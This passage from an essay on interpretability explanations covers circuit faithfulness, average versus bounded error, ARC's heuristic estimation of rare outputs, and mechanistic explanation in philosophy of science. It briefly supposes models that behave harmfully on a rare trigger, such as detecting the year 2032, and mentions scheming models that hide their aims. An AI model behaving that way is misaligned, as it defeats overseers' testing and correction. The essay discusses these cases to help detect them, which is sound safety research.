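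They hoped to avoid the problem by extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models next. That can be hard. In work on closing quotations, Somani obtained a proof only after replacing one of the model's heads. In both projects, the researchers had to change the model to get a clean explanation of how it closes quotations.

### Sarkar's six questions

Nobody seems to have put Sarkar's questions about approximations to these methods, so the answers below are a first attempt.

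| Question | Ablation circuits | Sparse autoencoders | Attribution graphs | Sparse-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it explicit? | Yes: a list of what is ablated | Yes: the difference x − x̂ | Yes for error terms; fixed attention is easier to overlook | Yes for removed connections; no for the gap to ordinary models |
| Can anyone correct it? | Partly, by restoring components | Partly, with more features | Exactly, but for one prompt at a time | Yes within the sparse model, by restoring connections |
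| Can anyone estimate its effect? | On average, but the result varies with the ablation | On average | Yes, for the prompt studied | On average, for simple tasks |
| Is it justified? | Mainly by the score, sometimes by new predictions | By the score and a hypothesis about features | By arithmetic for one prompt; by experiments beyond it | Partly by training, which makes most weights exactly zero |
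| Does it depend on context? | Yes: on the prompts and the replacement values | Yes: on the layer and the training text | Almost entirely | Yes: on the task |
| Is it contrary to fact? | Yes: the ablated components really do vary | Yes, if x̂ stands in for x | Yes, for any prompt that changes the attention | No for the zeros; yes if the model stands in for an ordinary one |

The methods are strongest at making explicit what an explanation leaves out. Wang's team could name every head they removed, whereas a biologist who writes "the rest of the cell" cannot list what the phrase covers. Interpretability researchers can also calculate the error on any input by running both the original model and the substitute, which geneticists have no comparable way to do. But they have no way to predict how large the error will be on inputs that nobody has run.

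Justification is the weakest point. A high faithfulness score is poor evidence for a circuit that researchers chose because of that score. Similarly, if a geneticist chooses a penetrance of 0.2 to fit a figure, that figure doesn't support the choice. To justify the circuit, we need a prediction about something other than the score.

Wang's team predicted that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause. The team admits that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Still, this result seems better evidence for the three-step explanation than the 87 per cent figure, because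 nobody had adjusted the circuit to produce it.

Norton's distinction between approximations and idealisations helps with the last question. A circuit with a stated error is an approximation, because it describes GPT-2 inexactly. A sparse model is a separate system that can be described exactly. It becomes an idealisation only when someone uses it to understand ordinary models, which requires a reason to think that the two work alike.

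### Average errors and rare behaviour

Faithfulness, loss recovered and the scores for graphs are all averages. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, such as a logit difference, and S(x) the output of the substitute. There are two quite different things we might know:

- Average error: the mean of |M(x) − S(x)| over some set of inputs is ε.
- Bounded error: |M(x) − S(x)| ≤ ε for every input x.

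A bound on the error lets us draw a conclusion about each input by comparing the bound with the gap between the two answers, as in the proofs for small networks. If we know only the average error, we can limit how many inputs go wrong, but we can't tell which ones. By Markov's inequality, if the average error is ε, at most a share ε/t of the inputs can have an error of t or more. For example, if the average error is 0.1, at most 5 per cent of the inputs can have an error of 2 or more. This limit applies only to the set of inputs over which we took the average.

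Wang's version of faithfulness compares two averages, so errors on individual sentences can cancel out. If a circuit's logit difference were 3 too high on half the sentences and 3 too low on the other half, its faithfulness would still be 100 per cent.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 small 100,000 sentences of the "Mary and John" kind, and it chose the wrong name in 884. Wang's circuit of 26 heads had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this test. It matched the model's choice on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right name.

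Together, these figures mean that the circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8 per cent of all sentences. The rule "always choose the indirect object", which refers to none of the model's components, agrees with the model slightly more often, on 99.1 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues found that the "Mary and John" circuits reproduced wrong answers less well than right ones, even when the model was equally close to undecided on both. They made this comparison because a model is often nearly undecided when it makes an error, and a small disturbance can then change its answer. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. They also looked for circuits in a small Gemma model that answers science questions, using examples of which it got 38 per cent wrong. A circuit with 1 per cent of the connections preserved 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers and 54.4 per cent of its wrong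 ones.

The team could trace causes of the missing errors. They searched for heads to add to Wang's circuit at particular positions in the sentence, and found 63 additions that helped. On 26,000 new sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 169 of the model's 225 errors, up from 32, but lost 106 of the right answers. Many of the newly reproduced errors depended on what John was giving. When the team replaced the information about the object with information from a sentence about a snack, 107 of these 137 errors disappeared. The three-step explanation does not mention the object, and nothing in an average over all sentences suggested that it should.

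The behaviour that matters for safety may be far rarer than this. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in 100,000, perhaps when it meets a particular phrase, and an explanation leaves out the mechanism responsible. A test on 100 random prompts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one that triggers the behaviour, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 300,000 prompts. The average loss would also change very little. If the substitute's loss were 10 higher than the model's on each prompt that triggers the behaviour and equal to it on all others, the average would rise by only 0.0001. In the example with losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, this would lower the loss recovered by 0.002 percentage points.

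Zhang's team could improve the circuit because they knew which sentences the model got wrong. No such list covers phrases that have never come up in testing. A bound that held for every prompt would cover those phrases without anyone having to find them, but proofs of such bounds have so far worked only for small networks, or for narrow sets of inputs in larger ones.

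## Calculated estimates that rest on stated assumptions

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case, and an average error on test inputs can miss rare behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, is trying a third approach. Its researchers calculate properties of a network's output from its weights, as in a proof. But where they don't know how two quantities are related, they use a default assumption instead of allowing for every possibility. The result is a heuristic estimate, a best guess that can change when someone points out a fact it left out.

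A heuristic estimate, unlike a compact proof, assumes that many small errors do not all have the same sign unless there is a reason to think they do.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take their main default from the way mathematicians already reason. If we know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how the two are related, we estimate

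E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

where E stands for the average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

About one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, so if we treat x and x + 2 being prime as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)². We can then adjust this estimate for connections between the two numbers. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Smaller corrections reduce this doubling to an increase of about 30 per cent. Assuming independence gives the same initial estimate for x and x + 1, but one of them is always even, so they can't both be prime when x is above 2.

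The same paper gives the example of a circuit with three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, whose last gate is an XOR of two AND gates. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, each AND gate is on with probability 3/8, and the circuit outputs 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47 per cent. The circuit actually outputs 1 for two of the eight possible input combinations, or 25 per cent, because the AND gates share an input and tend to be on together.

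Apart from the presumption of independence, every step in these arguments is an ordinary deduction. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore calls the method "deductive estimation". Nagel's derivation of the gas law also assumes that molecules are independent. Nagel lists this as a premise, whereas Christiano and colleagues assume independence until they learn otherwise.

### A neuron with a hundred inputs

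Suppose a ReLU neuron has 100 inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every weight is 0.1. The inputs are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The neuron's output is ReLU(z), where z is 0.1 times the sum of the inputs. The mean of z is 0, and its variance is

Var(z) = Σ wᵢ² + Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ

The second sum runs over all 9,900 ordered pairs of different inputs, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j. If σ is the square root of this variance, the mean output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ.

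If we know nothing about the correlations, we presume they are zero. The variance is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the mean output is 0.40. Suppose we then learn that every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.1. Each ordered pair adds only 0.001 to the variance, but together they add 9.9.

| Inputs and weights | Variance of z | Mean output | Chance of an output above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 1 | 0.40 | 1 in 32,000 |
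| All correlations 0.1 | 10.9 | 1.32 | 11% |
| All correlations 0.1, but half the weights are −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 1 in 80,000 |
| All correlations 1 | 100 | 3.99 | 34% |

The assumption is explicit, we can correct it by putting in the real correlations, and we can calculate how much difference it makes. The difference depends on what we are estimating. In the second row, the default makes the mean output about three times too low, but the chance of an output above 4 about 3,600 times too low. The difference also depends on the weights. When half of them are negative, the same correlations mostly cancel out and the default is nearly right.

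Each input's mean and variance are enough to prove only that the mean output is between 0 and 3.99. The heuristic estimate is a single value in that range.

Knowing every correlation may still not be enough if the inputs are not jointly Gaussian. Suppose that half the time all 100 inputs are zero, and otherwise they are independent Gaussians with variance 2. Each input still has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair still has zero correlation, but the mean output is 0.28 instead of 0.40. To detect this difference, we need higher-order cumulants, which measure, among other things, how three or more values vary together in ways that pairwise correlations miss.

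### Rare outputs in small language models

The centre wants such estimates mainly because some failures are too rare to find by testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how assuming independence could make rare events easier to estimate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition separately would take about three million runs, whereas seeing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

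Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or Spanish tokens. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs, in which even the most likely of these tokens would be the top prediction less than once on average.

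Their heuristic method takes the activations from just before the model's final step in each run and splits them into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. The two parts are uncorrelated, and the method assumes they are also independent, so it can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. It gets about 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,536 runs and counts how many would produce the token. The estimate therefore depends on real runs of the model as well as its weights.

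The main competitor was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token likely and then corrects for having looked in unusual places. Wu and Hilton scored a true probability p and an estimate q by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The score is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. These are the averages, after a simple rescaling of each method's estimates:

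| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Presuming the two parts independent | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, one token position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, allowing for interactions | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row shows roughly what ordinary sampling achieves here. The heuristic method beat ordinary sampling but lost to both kinds of importance sampling, and its advantage over a constant guess was smaller in the four-layer model than in the one-layer model. Many more runs improved it only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption itself was poor.

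They remain interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, which may be impossible. For example, SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but if we treat the output bits as random, we can estimate the chance of getting that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more definite goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Estimating a network's average output from N random runs typically gives a squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. According to the principle, there is always an explanation of the network's structure that lets an estimator do at least as well with about the same amount of computation, and that is no longer than the network's list of weights, up to a constant factor.

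In the first version of the principle, the explanation could contain the answer, and the estimator could repeat it. This is as uninformative as Needham's one-line deduction, in which the bridge law already contains the result. The centre solved this by requiring good answers to questions about the network chosen at random from a set too large to list in the explanation.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word the centre admits it cannot define formally. Roughly, its estimates must not rely on the inputs tried so far being representative of the rest. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because no structural reason has been found to expect the same output on the other inputs.

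In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did what the title describes for wide feedforward networks with random weights. They assume the inputs are independent Gaussians and calculate approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. First-order cumulants capture little more than the means, and second-order cumulants add variances and correlations. They tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

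They proved that the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width of the layers and K is the highest order they track. When the required accuracy is high enough, sampling takes about n times as much computation as their best method. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that each neuron applies a polynomial function. ReLU is not a polynomial, but they expect the result to extend to other functions.

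To test the method, they built random ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide and found the true averages from about 17 billion runs. At width 256, sampling would have needed around 1,000 times as much computation to match their best methods in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

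They also estimated how often a neuron's value would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, their typical error was under 30 per cent for events as rare as one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have found no such events. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports performance matching that of sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has.

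Random networks are a favourable case because different neurons in a wide random layer are only weakly correlated and about half the weights are negative, as in the third row of the neuron table. Even so, when the team left two adjustments out of the approximation, one of which treats a neuron's relation to itself more carefully than its relation to other neurons, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

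Training selects weights for their combined effect, so there is less reason to expect correlations to cancel in a trained network. The team used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees on the estimates do not cover partly trained networks.

### Objections and replies

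A heuristic estimate can give a high probability to a false claim. Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption of independence to the equation a³ + b³ = c³ and get a probability of 1 that it has solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones, so the possible solutions are far from independent. The calculation accounted only for chance and left out the possibility that the independence assumption was wrong.

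They reply that this kind of failure is unusual. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. The same method predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. This record is encouraging, but it comes from number theory, where mathematicians have had centuries to find the important connections, far longer than anyone has spent examining the activations of a language model.

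More information can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1. With no further information, we estimate their sum as 0. If someone proves that A is 1, our estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled our error from 1 to 2. Someone could therefore mislead us without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention.

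There is also no agreed test for a good estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, but know of no estimator with all six. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. One of their candidates, which tracks only selected correlations, sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The matching sampling principle avoids some of this difficulty by comparing estimates with sampling, which is well understood, but it still depends on the undefined word "mechanistic".

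The most serious doubt is about scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which uses a form of sampling to study trained transformers, points out that the centre's guarantees are for random networks whose inputs follow a known formula. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the centre, accepts in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve a simple set of random mathematics problems. He thinks it very likely that a good explanation exists, but gives a less than 50 per cent chance that finding one is not much harder than training the model. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

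Even a good explanation of a model's performance might miss the behaviour that matters most. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant notes that an explanation of limited length would have to cover scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, while leaving out countless other things that, like scheming, contribute nothing to performance. A researcher at ARC replied in 2026 that it now has clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

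A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* would prefer a less ambitious project that improves and tests the assumptions people make when they analyse a model statistically. This seems a sensible start, because researchers can check an independence assumption on events common enough to sample before relying on it for rare ones. Passing that check would still be limited evidence, since a correlation that hardly affects the average can greatly change the probability of a rare event.

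### A rule for approximate inference

Sarkar wanted to replace deduction with a broader class of inferences but did not specify which ones. The presumption of independence is a reasonable candidate because it determines what to conclude when information is missing.

Unlike a deduced conclusion, a heuristic estimate can change when we learn more. A conclusion that follows logically from some premises still follows when we add another, but the estimate for the neuron rises from 0.40 to 1.32 when we add the correlations. Needham could turn the first estimate into a deduction by listing "the inputs are independent" as a premise. This works well for one neuron, but a large network has far too many groups of activations for anyone to list an assumption about each. A general rule for filling the gaps is therefore more useful.

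By Sarkar's six questions, the presumption is explicit and correctable, and we could calculate its effect exactly for the neuron. It depends on context and is often contrary to fact, since activations in a trained network are rarely independent. Its justification varies most. Wide random networks have a theorem about the average error, but for a trained network the main justification is often that nobody has noticed a correlation, which is weak evidence unless someone has looked for one.

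The presumption of independence is better in one respect than the geneticist's adjustable penetrance. It sets a correlation to zero before anyone sees the answer, so the estimate can turn out wrong. Researchers lose this advantage if they keep adding correlations until the estimate matches the measured output. They would then need to test the result on a quantity they had not used to decide when to stop, such as the same network's output on a different kind of text.

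## Whether a mechanistic explanation needs a derivation

Proofs and heuristic estimates both calculate something about the output from the weights. Biologists explain most things without any such calculation. They explain how the heart pumps blood by describing chambers that contract and relax, valves that stop the blood from flowing backwards, and the timing that coordinates them, without deducing the pumping from a law.

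Many philosophers of science think that a description of this kind, which they call a mechanistic explanation, is an explanation in its own right and not an incomplete deduction. If they are right, an account of a circuit could explain what a network does even when the behaviour doesn't strictly follow from the account.

### Parts, operations and organisation

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. One of their examples is how cells use oxygen to make ATP, a molecule that stores energy from food. We could treat the 1:3 ratio of oxygen to ATP as a law and deduce from it what happens in a particular cell, but we would still not know why the ratio holds. It is 1:3 because the main process for making ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends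 in water.

They also searched journal article titles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis". This is good evidence that biologists look for mechanisms rather than laws, but it can't show that they would have been wrong to look for deductions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) contains better arguments against deduction. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can equally well deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, in the XOR network with two hidden neurons, if the output, h₁ − 2·h₂, is 0 and h₁ is 2, then h₂ must be 1. That deduction is valid, but the output doesn't explain the activation of a neuron that helped to produce it. An explanation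 has to follow the direction in which the network computes, whereas a valid deduction can run in either direction.

A deduction may also be no more than a redescription. We learn nothing from hearing that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue". Saying that a language model refused a request because its refusal feature was active may be the same kind of redescription, unless we can say what activates the feature and how it changes the output.

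The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver therefore require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to parts or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations. They require only some of the mechanism's details. On the sentences about Mary and John, the rule "always choose the indirect object" agrees with GPT-2 small slightly more often than the circuit of 26 heads does. Comparing these two scores can't show which one explains how GPT-2 small works. Kaplan and Craver's standard correctly implies that the circuit explains something about how it works and that the rule explains nothing, because the rule mentions nothing inside GPT-2 small.

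Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that scientists reason about mechanisms with diagrams and simulations more than with logic. The biologist Christian de Duve, for example, remembered diagrams from another scientist's papers and worked out that a liver enzyme was probably attached to a structure inside the cell. That led to his discovery of the lysosome.

The contrast between simulation and logic is much weaker for neural networks. A simulation of a heart only approximates the heart, but a record of running a network is a derivation of its output. The question of whether an explanation needs a derivation therefore arises only when the description leaves something out, as nearly every published circuit does.

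### Whether this is still reduction

Craver doesn't count mechanistic explanation as reduction, but Bechtel and Abrahamsen call going down from a mechanism to its parts "a kind of reduction". In their view it differs from Nagel's kind because his lowest level has to account for everything, whereas mechanisms at different levels explain different things, and the lower explanations don't replace the higher ones. Scientists also have to study the larger mechanism that contains a smaller one, because it may alter what the smaller one does. Yeast cells ferment glucose only when there is no oxygen, and we couldn't learn from a list of the enzymes involved whether there is any.

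Other philosophers see much less distance between reduction and mechanistic explanation. Schaffner (2006), in *Reduction*, analysed research on why some worms feed alone and others in groups, and found both reductive and non-reductive aspects in one of its models. He thinks that sweeping reductions in biology tend not to hold up on closer inspection, leaving patchy explanations, some of which are still extremely important. Van Riel goes further and treats reductive explanation as a close relative of mechanistic explanation. Nagel's own work gives this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his remark that we will have explained headaches once we know the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions in which they occur, which sounds more like a search for a mechanism than a deduction of one theory from another.

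Much of this disagreement is about the word "reduction". Both sides explain a whole by its parts, and Nagel never thought that biologists should give up genes for quantum mechanics. *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction* lists Sarkar among the philosophers who moved from theory reduction to mechanistic, causal or ontological reduction. It argues that theory reduction, the older approach, is still worth having, partly because evolution and ecology may have mathematical laws. The case for keeping it is stronger for neural networks, because their lowest level is entirely exact mathematics.

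Whether the explanation has to include a deduction remains in dispute. Needham argued for deducing on the grounds that it exposes hidden assumptions, and that argument applies well here. Anyone who tried to deduce GPT-2's answer from the 26 heads in Wang's circuit would immediately find that they also needed the unexplained neurons, even though a diagram of the circuit looks complete. So attempting a derivation is a good way to find out what an explanation is missing, even if the explanation doesn't need one.

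### Explaining how a whole network works

Writers on interpretability mostly side with the mechanists. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object to what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers build a separate tool for each situation that calls for an explanation. One such tool, LIME, shows which parts of an input mattered most for one classification. That may be all a particular user needs, but no collection of such results explains how the system works. Kästner and Crook want to know the system's functional organisation, meaning which components do what and how they work together.

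Their example of why this matters is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone, a mistake that ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted. A tool like LIME could identify the label as important, but it couldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label over the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

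Their main case is a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves and traced their inputs back through five layers and about 50,000 weights. The earliest neurons detect simple patterns of light and dark, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last combine those into curves. The team ruled out a rival explanation, that the neurons detected particular curved objects, by testing them on artificial images of curves with varied colour and filling. One of them then followed the explanation to set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and this circuit responded to images in much the same way as the original.

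Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were wrong. It is much better evidence than a set of labels, because it shows that the described method is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses only that method, and "much the same way" allows for images on which the two circuits differ. The case also covers only one family of neurons in the first five layers, so it doesn't explain how the whole classifier decides what is in a photograph.

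### Matching the steps as well as the answer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a standard that separates an explanation of how a network works from a lucky imitation of it. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful over some set of inputs to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own.

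The XOR network shows the difference. Suppose someone proposes that it works like this:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = g₁ + g₂

| Inputs | Network's h₁ and h₂ | Proposed g₁ and g₂ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The proposal gets every output right but gets the hidden neurons wrong in two of the four cases. It is a valid way to compute XOR, but this network does it differently. The mistake would show up on other inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs 1 and the proposal outputs 0.

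Explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree, so it is closer to Sarkar's approximations than to Nagel's deductions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers are not mainly interested in proving theorems. But "closely match" doesn't specify how close the match must be. In the network that checks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, a final value of 0 means "yes" and 0.01 means "no". An explanation that always put this value at 0 would never be off by more than 0.01, but it would be wrong on half of the inputs.

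Another difficulty is that most explanations don't supply activations. To compare a sentence like "The model discards the repeated name" with a list of numbers, someone has to choose a map from one to the other. An unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself, as the experiments on language models with random weights showed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues disagree, and suggest that there may be no single true set of features. When researchers train sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, the larger ones often split one feature into several narrower ones. Many people take this to mean that the true features are still undiscovered. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to biology, where researchers study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the correct way to divide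 up life. Different divisions of a network may likewise suit different purposes, such as controlling its output or detecting deception.

Both sides are partly right. A given input produces only one list of activations, so that list can rule out explanations like the rival account of XOR. But many groupings of those activations into features and circuits could fit the same list, and the activations give no reason to prefer one grouping over another.

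### Guarding against explanations that fit anything

In a second paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, the same two researchers say that an explanation of a network need not be a deduction from laws, though they count an appeal to general laws as a virtue. Among the other virtues they adopt is one from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They define this with a score,

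hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability that explanation E gives to what researchers observed, and k(E) is a measure of how complicated E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

This definition is meant to penalise explanations that people keep patching to fit the results, but it doesn't catch them all. For example, the geneticist chose a penetrance of 0.2 to fit a figure. Changing it to 0.3 would make the explanation fit worse and no simpler, so its score would fall. The explanation therefore counts as hard to vary, even though the geneticist could have fitted a different figure just as well by choosing another penetrance. The definition misses this because it uses only the data in hand. Fruitfulness, another virtue on the list, does better. It is the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when the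 explanation was proposed.

### What networks understand

Freeborn applies the Nagel-Schaffner model directly, but to what networks understand about the world rather than to how people explain networks. In Freeborn's account, a network has structural understanding of something if it contains a model whose parts correspond to parts of that thing and preserve the relations between them. Reductive understanding requires a model that is good enough for approximate predictions and whose properties can be derived from a more basic description of the thing.

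One of the cases is a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The team could still read the position of the pieces from the model's activations, with an error rate of about 2 per cent per square. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal in that position. Freeborn counts this as real understanding, but concludes that what networks learn is usually structural and rarely reductive. Training rewards low error, and learning a patchwork of local regularities is often the easiest way to achieve it.

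How well a network understands a subject doesn't determine how well we can explain the network. A researcher might deduce exactly which sums a network gets wrong, even if the network does arithmetic with a mix of rules of thumb. A network might also have an elegant understanding of a subject that nobody can find in its weights.

Freeborn also describes a philosophical dispute that does concern explanations of networks. In 2022 Prasetya argued that these explanations don't really explain, because explaining means deriving many things from a few reusable patterns of argument, and each trained network needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that an explanation can unify less than Newton's mechanics and still be an explanation. Their reply seems right, and the rotation method for addition also counts against Prasetya's premise that each network needs its own derivation,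 since researchers have found the same pattern in many separately trained networks.

One of Freeborn's conditions is that the links between a network's internal states and the world must be fixed when the network is put to use, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to make it look successful. Researchers could usefully apply the same rule to their own bridge laws by fixing a feature's label before they see the behaviour they want it to explain.

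### Which of Sarkar's grades a circuit reaches

Sarkar distinguished three kinds of reduction. Weak reductions only draw on the rules of a more basic domain. Abstract hierarchical reductions also arrange the system in levels, and in strong reductions those levels are physical parts and wholes. He had genetics in mind, so applying these categories to a neural network takes some interpretation.

The weak grade requires the behaviour to result only from the rules of the lower domain. The XOR network meets this requirement because its rules are addition, multiplication and ReLU. The rules in Wang's circuit, such as "this head copies the name it attends to", each summarise a great deal of arithmetic. Sarkar accepted explanations that treat proteins as keys in locks, so he would have little reason to object to such a summary if someone has checked it against the weights. An attribution graph is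 more doubtful, because its output doesn't result from its features alone until someone explains the error terms.

The next grade requires levels that researchers have a reason to accept apart from the explanation. These are levels of parts and wholes, running from weights to neurons or heads, then to circuits and the whole network. People use "level" in a different sense when they call edges "low-level" features and faces "high-level" ones, because a neuron that detects edges comes before a neuron that detects faces and helps to activate it, but isn't part of it. Engineers fix most of the part-whole levels before training begins, so a circuit made of heads or neurons meets the criterion. Features from a sparse autoencoder meet it less clearly, because which features there are depends partly on the size chosen for the autoencoder.

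Whether a circuit explanation can be a strong reduction depends on why we care about physical space, but there is a reasonable case that it can. An attention head is part of a network in the sense that it stops working if the network is deleted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists assign things to levels by whether one is a working part of another, not by size, and they allow a mechanism's parts to be spread out. Every network also runs on a physical machine, which stores each weight somewhere.

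The explanation doesn't depend on where the computation physically happens, which is a problem for the last point. A company may divide a single layer among several chips, and one chip may compute layer 1 and then reuse the same circuits for layer 2. If someone copies the network to another building, every physical location changes but the explanation stays the same. Classical genetics falls short of a strong reduction for the same reason.

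By Sarkar's definition, then, a good circuit explanation is an abstract hierarchical reduction. Missing the higher grade matters very little. Physical parts are valuable in biology because scientists can isolate, examine and alter them independently of the theory they are testing. Researchers can do the same with the parts of a network, and more precisely. If the third criterion required parts that people can examine separately, instead of parts in space, circuits of heads and neurons would meet it. Sarkar's grades don't measure whether the behaviour follows strictly from the explanation.

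### What each standard is good for

How strict an explanation should be depends on what it is for. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner with CLIP's weakness. Finding neurons that respond to both words and pictures would be enough for the engineers to suspect that a written label might fool the scanner. They could then test it with labels, find out how often it fails and retrain it. An approximate explanation is fine for this kind of debugging because it only has to suggest where to look.

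An explanation without a derivation may also be enough for prediction. If the engineers test several thousand labelled bags, they can predict roughly how the scanner will do on similar bags, but not how it will do against a smuggler who has spent a month looking for the one label that works. That would require a guarantee covering every label, which only a derivation could give. To derive it, someone would first have to define exactly which images count as "a bag containing a weapon, with any label on it".

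Steering, which means altering a model's activations to change its behaviour, requires the least from an explanation. If strengthening a pattern of activations makes a model more honest in tests, an engineer can use that change without knowing how the pattern arises or what most of the model is doing. The tests justify using it, though not in situations very different from those tested.

Regulators seem to want something in between. Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of those systems. An approximate explanation could help a lot with that, provided it comes with an honest account of where it fails.

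### Whether a large model fits into an explanation

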